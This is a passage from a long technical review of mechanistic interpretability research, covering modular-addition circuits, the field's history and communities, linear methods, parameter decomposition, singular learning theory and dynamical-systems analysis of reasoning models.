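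A coset neuron adds one number for the left permutation and one for the right, and the two sum to zero exactly when the product belongs to the neuron's coset. A nonzero total is evidence against membership, but ReLU discards the negative totals by setting them to zero. If this is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve even a network trained with ReLU, which the representation account gave no reason to expect. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

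The two accounts turned out to be compatible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the neurons have both properties because the representation permutes a small, fixed set of vectors. This also solved a puzzle from the earlier work, which was why networks learn one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest such set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits take 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

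Even so, Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their 100 networks. They also repeated the coset interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction, so passing those tests was weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

Cosets don't obviously help with addition modulo 113, because a group with a prime number of elements contains no smaller groups except the trivial one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, therefore define approximate cosets, roughly the sets of numbers on which a single-frequency neuron is active. For example, modulo 7, a wave of frequency 2 is positive at 3, 0 and 4, each 4 more than the last modulo 7. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and several frequencies together identify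 it.

The exact version of this is the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. By analogy, McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from trained networks fit a logarithmic curve closely. With a modulus of 66, which does have exact cosets, networks used the frequencies that produce them more often than others. The Fourier account alone implies neither result. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, an exception that nobody has explained.

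### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have a separate dispute about how the network gets from two circles to one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They argue that it needs attention to do the multiplying, and that a transformer with fixed attention weights uses a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The weakness is that midpoints near the centre give a faint signal. These are the pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, with $k=1$:

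| Pair | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pizza scores are $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so the pizza account predicts that the network's confidence depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 59. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero at certain differences. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention still scored 100%.

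"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that small changes in architecture can lead networks to learn different algorithms. That would make it harder to draw general lessons from small networks. There may be more variety than the two algorithms in the title, since only 34% of the paper's successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings.

### One algorithm or several?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, returned to this question with tools from geometry and topology. They grouped neurons by frequency and treated each group's activations on all 3,481 input pairs as one cloud of points. Just before the ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron computes

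$$\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R).$$

They proved that the phases determine the shape of the cloud. If $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron, the cloud is a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases vary independently, the cloud is a torus in four dimensions. Under these assumptions, the circle from the clock algorithm can't occur at this stage.

They then checked which shapes occur in practice:

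- In clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in a group. Both clouds were discs.
- Across hundreds of trained networks, they recorded the inputs that activate each neuron most. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Each was 0.17 to 0.21 from an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side.
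- They counted holes with persistent homology. First layers with either kind of attention were mostly discs, the side-by-side MLP had a torus, and later layers moved towards a circle.

They conclude that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. Every network maps a torus, the space of all pairs $(a,b)$, to a circle, the space of answers, and a disc is a torus projected onto fewer dimensions. They also predicted a torus in the first layer, which neither earlier account included.

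This is convincing about the first layer, but "the same algorithm" is slightly too strong. One of Zhong's measures, which compares how the output responds to each input, still separates the two kinds of attention clearly (0.775 on the same distance scale). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with learned attention already carry a term in $a+b$, so attention does a little of the multiplying. That may be why losing its other circles harmed one example network less than the other. A topological comparison would not detect such a difference, because a disc remains a disc however the confidence varies across it.

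Most of the readings therefore describe one mechanism at different levels. For modular addition, "rotation", "representation" and "circle" name the same object, and approximate cosets describe which inputs activate the neurons. The real conflicts were over narrower factual questions, such as whether networks on $S_5$ multiply matrices explicitly and whether attention or the MLP does the multiplying. Interventions and close study of the weights did more to settle these questions than the choice of vocabulary did.

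### Why this task flatters every method

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because researchers already knew the algebra and therefore which waves, subgroups and representations could matter. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) computes, before training starts, the subspace that a network will learn, using only the group's multiplication table and how the group acts on the inputs. Researchers have no such table for English. Stander and colleagues list other advantages, including a small model and access to every possible input, but still found the work difficult.

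The traditions' findings also don't independently confirm one another here, because the symmetry of modular addition links waves, rotations and circles, so a method that finds one will nearly always find the others. $S_5$ was a better test because the accounts could disagree there, and for a while they did.

Even within modular arithmetic, some tasks are harder to analyse than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not every operation has a known formula to look for, and that the best measure of progress differs between addition and multiplication.

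### From modular addition to language models

The circuit does reappear when modular addition is part of a larger task. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a transformer that must first look up the values of variables, and one of its neurons matches the theoretical wave for frequency 11 almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in a model that generates its answer as an image. But both models were trained on modular addition, which would favour learning this circuit.

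Only part of the analysis of addition modulo a prime carries over to Llama-3.1-8B, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that track remainders when the model calculates weekdays. These neurons are also periodic, and combining them resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem more than a single rotating clock. But their periods suit decimal numbers, not a seven-day week, as one would expect of a model that does ordinary addition first.

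## How the traditions entered the field and why some spread further

Modular addition is unusual because researchers from so many mathematical traditions have studied it. In interpretability as a whole, directions and dictionaries have received far more attention than loops or codes, partly because of who brought each idea to the field and when.

### Who brought what

The oldest source is connectionism, a movement in psychology and early AI that modelled thinking with networks of simple units. Connectionists proposed distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. In 1986, Paul Smolensky argued that concepts need not correspond to individual units. Arora and colleagues cite this argument to explain why later researchers looked for something other than neurons. Barez and colleagues count research by Geoffrey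 Hinton from 1986 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although the field's name appeared more than thirty years later.

Neuroscience supplied sparse coding and, according to Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), several experimental methods. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied what cells in the visual cortex do by finding the images that excited them most. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they collect the texts that most activate a neuron. Neuroscientists also cool, burn or stimulate tissue to see what changes, much as interpretability researchers intervene on activations.

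Word vectors and probes came from language processing. In 2013, a program called word2vec popularised arithmetic on word vectors, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces steering vectors to this idea. Researchers in the same field were training probes on language models by 2016.

Causal methods came from statistics, philosophy and computer science. Vig's group brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, and Geiger and colleagues adapted a theory of causal abstraction that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019.

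Topology and combinatorics arrived later, mostly through mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes topology, geometry and algebra as "pure" fields now joining the linear algebra and probability that machine learning has always used. It notes that other fields developed these tools for their own problems, and predicts that tools designed for deep learning will be more useful.

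### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2018, the language-processing researchers had their own popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. In 2020, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. Many researchers had begun to distrust these maps.

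This was a new programme in computer vision. But when Olah's group moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021, other researchers had been asking similar questions about those models for about five years.

The two communities had little contact. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers often came from outside language processing, and many worried that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong and in chat groups. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities.

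Researchers in the older community complained that the newcomers were repeating their work. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Meng's group, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had used it in 2020. The guide also classified patching as mechanistic but Meng's paper, which relies on patching, as not mechanistic.

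The word "mechanistic" therefore came to have four meanings. Take a study in which language-processing researchers train a probe and make no interventions:

| Meaning | What qualifies | Does the probe study qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the community that grew up around Olah's work | No |
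| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe think the broad cultural meaning of "mechanistic" spread partly because the label attracted students, jobs and grants. The technical meaning is still unsettled, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community doesn't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

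The split harmed research because the newcomers repeated old arguments. For example, the 2020 debate over powerful probes recurred five years later as a debate over flexible maps in causal abstraction.

### Sharkey's two waves

Sharkey tells the history differently, using Thomas Kuhn's theory of science. In this theory, a paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Researchers solve puzzles within it until unexplained results pile up, and the resulting crisis may lead to a new paradigm. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm from connectionism and computational neuroscience, and has since gone through two smaller "waves" within that paradigm. This contradicts the common description of the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no paradigm yet.

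In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, just showing that a network contained interpretable structure was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons ended this wave. Sharkey finds it curious that they came as a surprise, since neuroscientists had been reporting similar cells under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998.

The second wave began in 2022 with superposition as the explanation and dictionaries as the remedy. By 2025, Sharkey saw another crisis. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, dictionary entries kept splitting, and nobody could say what it meant for a representation to span several layers. Dictionaries had also produced mixed results on practical tasks, and a discouraging report by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind seemed to be the final setback. Sharkey suggested that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, a method from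 Sharkey's own team that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

In a reply to the post, a reader with a neuroscience background pointed out that many of the inherited ideas date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped, and that scientists in every field disable things to see what happens. This is a good objection to treating ablation as inherited from neuroscience, but it is weaker for sparse coding, where interpretability researchers adopted a specific method.

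Another reader objected that Sharkey had left out research on explainable AI. This reader argued that Olah's term served to separate circuit research from older explanation methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods then ran into the same weaknesses. Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. The repeated argument over powerful probes is one example of an old weakness returning. Sharkey's history also omits the probing literature, so it describes one community better than the whole field.

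Sharkey concedes that someone who sees the field as part of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic, but doubts that the label should change what researchers do.

### From two papers to 447

One measure of the second wave is the number of papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The three papers they found from before 2022 used the phrase, or a close variant, for other ideas, such as the theory that people picture numbers along a line.

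Counts like these track the use of a phrase more accurately than the spread of an idea. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports this problem with searches for "mechanistic interpretability", which missed relevant research that didn't use the name and returned papers on unrelated subjects. The growth of the field also affects the counts. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers across three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. The count above tripled that year, so the field's growth could explain the latest rise, but it is less likely to explain the jump from 11 to 149.

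Lee and colleagues sorted a selection of papers by how they use the hypothesis. Their list has 38 papers that assume it to justify a method, such as a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector, and 20 that test whether or when it holds. The selection isn't a random sample, so these numbers don't give a ratio for the whole literature, but they show that many researchers treat the hypothesis as settled enough to build on.

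There can be good reason to use a linear method even if networks represent many things nonlinearly. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. They kept it linear so that the probe couldn't learn to parse sentences by itself.

### Do tools choose problems?

These numbers fit a more general suspicion, that researchers study whatever their tools can handle. The argument has three premises:

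1. A mathematical tradition fixes the unit of analysis, such as a direction, a dictionary entry or a loop.
2. The unit fixes the benchmark, because researchers need a score that applies to it.
3. The benchmark fixes what counts as progress, because a better score is the easiest improvement to publish.

If all three are true, a question that doesn't suit the unit will get little attention, however important it is.

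The first premise is only partly true. Someone who computes barcodes will find only pieces, loops and hollows, but causal inference works with whatever variables a researcher chooses. Even what Sharkey considers a single paradigm supported two units of analysis, neurons in the first wave and directions in the second.

Dictionaries are good evidence for the second premise. Their standard scores measure how few entries are active and how well the entries reconstruct the activations. Nobody needs to reconstruct a neuron's activation, so these scores can't show any advantage of using neurons.

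Researchers also reported the scores in a flattering way. Bushnaq objected that papers treated equal increases in loss as equally bad, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse for a language model than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. In the replies, Nanda admitted that researchers didn't know how to evaluate dictionaries.

But a benchmark does not have to favor one kind of unit. The faithfulness test for circuits works the same way whether the circuit consists of neurons or dictionary entries, and Arora and colleagues used it to compare the two.

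Shrinkage is the clearest example of the third premise. The penalty that keeps most dictionary values at zero also makes the remaining values too small. In 2024, several groups published improved autoencoders that corrected this. The corrections were useful, but they teach us little about the network because shrinkage is a defect of the autoencoder.

Some researchers, however, moved away from the benchmark. Google DeepMind's interpretability team included Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the lead author of two papers on improved autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly, and would measure its progress by empirical feedback. A large laboratory had changed what it counted as progress, so the third premise describes a strong pressure that doesn't always prevail.

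### Cost, backing and success

There are at least three other explanations for why linear methods spread.

Linear methods spread further partly because they need little computation. Reading a concept from an activation takes one dot product, an operation AI hardware is designed to do in enormous numbers. The Gradient notes that even researchers who study abstract symmetries usually represent them as matrices, because linear algebra is so well understood computationally. Finding loops in a large set of points takes far more computation, which probably helps explain why topology has stayed a speciality. But ease of computation can't explain why researchers preferred dictionaries to neurons, because neurons come with the model, whereas a dictionary requires training a second model, sometimes on billions of activations.

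Another possible explanation is that large laboratories and funders backed the traditions that spread further. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the whole community often focuses on research from Anthropic, and they list eleven follow-ups from 2024 to its 2023 work on dictionaries. Language-processing researchers had been publishing on sparse coding since 2018 without prompting a comparable response. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

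The comparison between 2018 and 2023 is imperfect because language models had become much more capable and more interesting to study. Laboratories have also backed more than one unit of analysis. OpenAI employed Olah and Cammarata while they studied neurons in image networks, and in 2023 it ran a project to describe neurons automatically. More recently, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Backing from laboratories seems to help any approach spread once some researchers have made a case for it.

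Linear methods such as probes and steering vectors spread further largely because they worked better. They gave usable results from a modest number of examples. Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labelled examples still usually detect harmful text better than single neurons do.

But Lee and colleagues point out that if a study never tries a non-linear alternative, it can't rule out that one would have worked better. In some later comparisons, the more popular method did not perform better. Wurgaft and colleagues steered models more cleanly along curves than along straight lines, and neurons worked as well as dictionaries for circuit analysis.

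Probes and steering vectors required few resources and gave good results, which is probably enough to explain their spread. This explanation fits dictionaries much less well, because they required many resources and had a mixed practical record. The prestige of the laboratories behind them and benchmarks designed around them seem to have mattered more, although dictionaries could also find concepts nobody had named, which probes couldn't.

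### Why the return to neurons took years

The renewed interest in neurons is a useful test because evidence eventually overturned a widespread assumption, though not completely. Few researchers in 2023 would have predicted that neurons could make circuits as compact as those from a dictionary. But inneratom-ai disputes how sparse neurons are in larger models, and Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream.

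Researchers had good reason at first to look for units other than neurons. Shone and Dunlap identify three observations behind the search: neurons fired on unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. The search also made sense because OpenAI's project could interpret hardly any neurons.

There was much less evidence that superposition was the cause. Cammarata says the researchers published only one example, the circuit with the car and dog neurons, and that Cammarata never saw another. A 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote had already presented the explanation based on how neurons grow during training, in what Cammarata now calls a "forgotten subsection".

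Weak tools made neurons seem harder to interpret than they were. Automated descriptions usually covered only what makes a neuron fire, so the description of the neuron that adds "John" to the output didn't mention John. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* to which a tool attributed unrelated functions because it analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

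Checking neurons thoroughly was also impractical. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 460,000 neurons, so a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 38 working years. This helps explain why nobody made a comprehensive case for neurons sooner, but not why researchers preferred large dictionaries, which had the same problem. AI agents can now write and test descriptions at this scale.

Newer architectures appear to produce more readable neurons than those available to researchers in 2019, so some of the delay may not have been a mistake.

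A minority kept working on neurons throughout, and Tigges and colleagues cite a series of such studies from 2021 onwards. But the theory of superposition already explained why neurons were hard to read, so researchers had little reason to ask whether their tools were at fault. Sharkey attributes the first crisis to the field's slowness to adopt mixed selectivity from neuroscience, but if Cammarata is right about the early image networks, the field later adopted that idea too readily.

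## Neglected questions about weights, training and how concepts are bound together

Researchers in the most widely adopted traditions tend to describe activations more often than weights, study finished networks instead of their training, explain one prediction at a time, and treat an activation as a sum of concepts. Each habit makes some question easy to overlook. Small groups of researchers have worked on all of these questions, with uneven results.

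### Taking the weights apart

A dictionary of activations lists the results of a network's computations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that finding a feature doesn't directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it. Elhage and colleagues could interpret the weights of their small transformers, but those models had no MLPs.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 matrix, and the only inputs it ever receives are multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can write the matrix as

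$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac32\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which takes the dot product of the input with one vector and multiplies a second vector by the result. For the input (1, 1), the term with (1, −1) contributes nothing, so we can delete it and still get the right output, (3, 3). For (1, −1), we can delete the other term. We could also split the matrix into its two columns, but then we would need both parts for each of these inputs. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so only the inputs give us a reason to prefer one. *Weights Read and Write Features* makes the same point about real networks, where the weights alone are consistent with many decompositions.

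Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a whole language model. Their method has four steps:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder, $W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$, so that the parts add up exactly to the original weights. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
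2. Train a second network to estimate how necessary each subcomponent is for each token. The estimate $g_c$ runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1, run the model, and penalise any change in its output. Choose some of these numbers at random, and search for others that do as much damage as possible.
4. Penalise high estimates, so that each token needs few subcomponents. Add a further penalty for subcomponents that many tokens need, which discourages one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.

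Step 3 is strict because an easier test would accept a useless answer. Someone could invent a separate set of weights to reproduce the model's output on each training example, then add a remainder so that everything sums to the model's actual weights. Switching on only the matching set for each example would reproduce the outputs perfectly, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This lookup table fails step 3 because leaving some of the other sets partly on ruins the output.

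The model had four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices (they left out the token vectors), and about 10,000 ended up in use. The average token needed 205. How well these parts reproduced the model depended on what happened to the rest:

| What runs | Loss | Share of the original training computation that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
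| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary subcomponents, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimate above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimate above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column is the measure Bushnaq used to criticise sparse autoencoders in 2024. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found is 10%, for an autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. A similar score for a whole network is an improvement, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

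The method also avoided feature splitting. When the researchers allowed eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, dictionaries that imitate an MLP's computation, used more entries whenever more were available.

Some of the results would be hard to find by studying attention heads. One head in the model attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But the subcomponents behind this behaviour have large weights in several heads. Removing one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other barely changed it.

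The decomposition is less reliable under harder tests. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of subcomponents, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. In one example, a circuit of 14 subcomponents correctly closed the bracket in "< u , v >" when the rest were off, but failed completely when the search chose which of the others to leave on. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't desirable, because a search can exploit rare coincidences, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

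They also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a standard form of fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge picking a favourable case.

More fundamentally, the method looks for a short description of the weights each token uses, while its inventors want a short description of the computation. They call the first "merely a proxy measure" for the second. The two can differ because of the model's non-linear steps. For example, listing two subcomponents that feed the same neuron takes little space, but their joint effect depends on where the sum of their contributions falls on the neuron's activation curve. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Similarly, their circuit graphs record how strongly one part influenced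 another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph.

Two later methods try to make decomposition more practical. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts, which takes much less computation. *Weights Read and Write Features* decomposes activations and weights together and describes each part of the weights by the features it reads and writes. This makes the search easier but the method more dependent on dictionaries, which seems a reasonable trade for deep models.

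### Why a structure formed

Analyzing a finished network can reveal an induction head but not why training produced one. Nanda and colleagues did follow a circuit for modular addition as it formed, but their measurements relied on knowing the final circuit.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, offers a measurement that doesn't need this knowledge. It deals with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Transformers are an example, because one can change an attention head's query and key matrices together without affecting their product. The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a solution. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum shrinks roughly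 as $\epsilon^\lambda$, leaving out a logarithmic factor.

With two weights, $u$ and $v$, measured from the trained values, we can work this out by hand:

| Extra loss | Region of low loss | $\lambda$ | Reduction in area when $\epsilon$ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | a disc | 1 | 100 times |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip | 1/2 | 10 times |
| $(u+v)^4$ | a wider strip | 1/4 | about 3 times |

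In the strips, we can raise $u$ and lower $v$ by the same amount without changing the loss. A low coefficient therefore means the weights can vary in many ways without harm, and researchers also read it as a sign of a simpler solution. Ordinary measures of curvature use only second derivatives, so they can't distinguish a direction where the loss rises as a fourth power from one where it doesn't rise at all.

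The coefficient could help explain why one structure wins over another. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits $n$ examples. Most of the probability goes to the region where

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

is lowest, where $L$ is the loss. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 569 and 628, so the learner prefers A. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 49,230, and it prefers B. The change comes at about 9,100 examples. More data can therefore move the learner quite suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate and complicated one. When two solutions have the same loss, the coefficient decides between them, and *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to connect training data with the structures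 a model learns.

Networks don't train by Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy for real training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether it is a useful one. They trained a two-layer language model with about three million weights and no MLPs. To estimate the coefficient at many points in training, they sampled nearby weights, favouring those with low loss, and averaged how much the loss rose. The estimate levelled off several times, and they used these plateaus to divide training into stages:

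| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | First-layer heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

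The attention heads that later formed the induction circuit started to share parts of the residual stream between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention patterns had changed measurably. The stages were similar when the researchers repeated training from other random starts.

This is encouraging because the coefficient marked the stages without any information about induction heads. However, it only indicates that something changed. Hoogland and colleagues knew to look for induction heads because earlier researchers had found them in the same kind of model. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500 the coefficient fell, which suggests that the model became simpler. No existing theory fully explains this fall.

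In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a more demanding test on Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 published checkpoints. They used interventions to find a circuit for closing brackets, made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. They then measured the geometry around each component's weights and compared it with the effect of removing that component.

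At the end of training, ranking the components by the estimated coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

The results during training were also mixed. Changes in curvature correlated with changes in a component's importance (median 0.51). But the correlation was nearly the same (0.50) when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's importance with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that all components share. A count of the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to individual components. It correlated with changes in importance for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09).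 Ji and colleagues explain that a component already in the circuit tends to become stronger along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

They also found that the usual sampling method moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. Its estimates at this scale may therefore describe a region well beyond the trained solution. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) reports that some measurements on toy networks followed the theory and others departed from it. For now, the coefficient seems more useful for dividing a small model's training into stages than for finding when a particular circuit forms in a large one.

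### Computation that takes many steps

A circuit usually explains how a model predicts a single token. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, so even a perfect circuit for one token would leave out most of the reasoning.

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes over time, already has a method for networks that work in many steps. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and uses the same weights to update a single vector after each word, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$. *Chaos in reason* (2026) credits David Sussillo and Omri Barak with showing that fixed points, the states that an update leaves unchanged, can explain what such networks do. The analysis goes like this:

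1. Hold the input constant and search for states that the update barely changes, so that $F(h^*, x) \approx h^*$.
2. Near each of these states, approximate the update by a matrix $J$, so that a small deviation $\delta$ becomes $J\delta$ one step later.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of $J$. A deviation along an eigenvector shrinks if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, grows if it is larger, and persists if it is close to 1.

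After ten words, a deviation along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size, while one along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 90%. A network can use a direction with an eigenvalue this close to 1 as memory.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied this to networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The almost-fixed states lay along a line. Positive words push the network's state one way along it and negative words the other, so the position on the line keeps a running total. A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The network stored the total along a direction in which deviations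 last a long time, and the temporary effects of the two words along directions in which deviations fade. Finding the fixed points therefore led to a mechanism, which computing barcodes or steering vectors rarely does.

Researchers would have to adapt this method before using it on a language model that reasons over many tokens. The layers of a standard transformer have different weights, so no single update repeats within a token. The whole network runs again for every new token, but it also uses stored keys and values from all the earlier ones. This store grows with each token, so the full state can never return to an earlier value. Researchers would need a fixed-size summary of this state, such as the model's current estimate of the answer, and would have to show that the summary determines what happens next.

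Another obstacle is that the model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a small change in an activation either changes the choice or doesn't. A matrix that tracks small deviations can't describe such jumps, so the analysis would have to cover many possible continuations. Useful reasoning also has to progress, so the path may be more informative than any resting point.

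Looped language models remove some of these difficulties because they run the same block of layers repeatedly before they produce a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) found that in many such models each layer of the block approaches its own fixed point, so the activations settle into a repeating cycle. As this happens, the attention heads' behaviour also becomes constant. Each pass through the block has stages of computation similar to those in an ordinary transformer.

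Even here, the state has to include more than one vector. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines it as the hidden vectors of all the tokens together with their stored keys and values. In a looped model called Huginn, tokens settled after different numbers of passes, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. A token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of passes it took to settle.

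*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a stable fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning. That may be true, but a model can also settle on a wrong answer. The research on sentiment went further by using the eigenvalues to work out what the network remembered. Most research on written reasoning is even further from identifying a mechanism, since it measures overall properties, such as how often a chain of thought returns to a similar state. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that reasoning in hidden vectors has been studied even less.

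### Who bites whom

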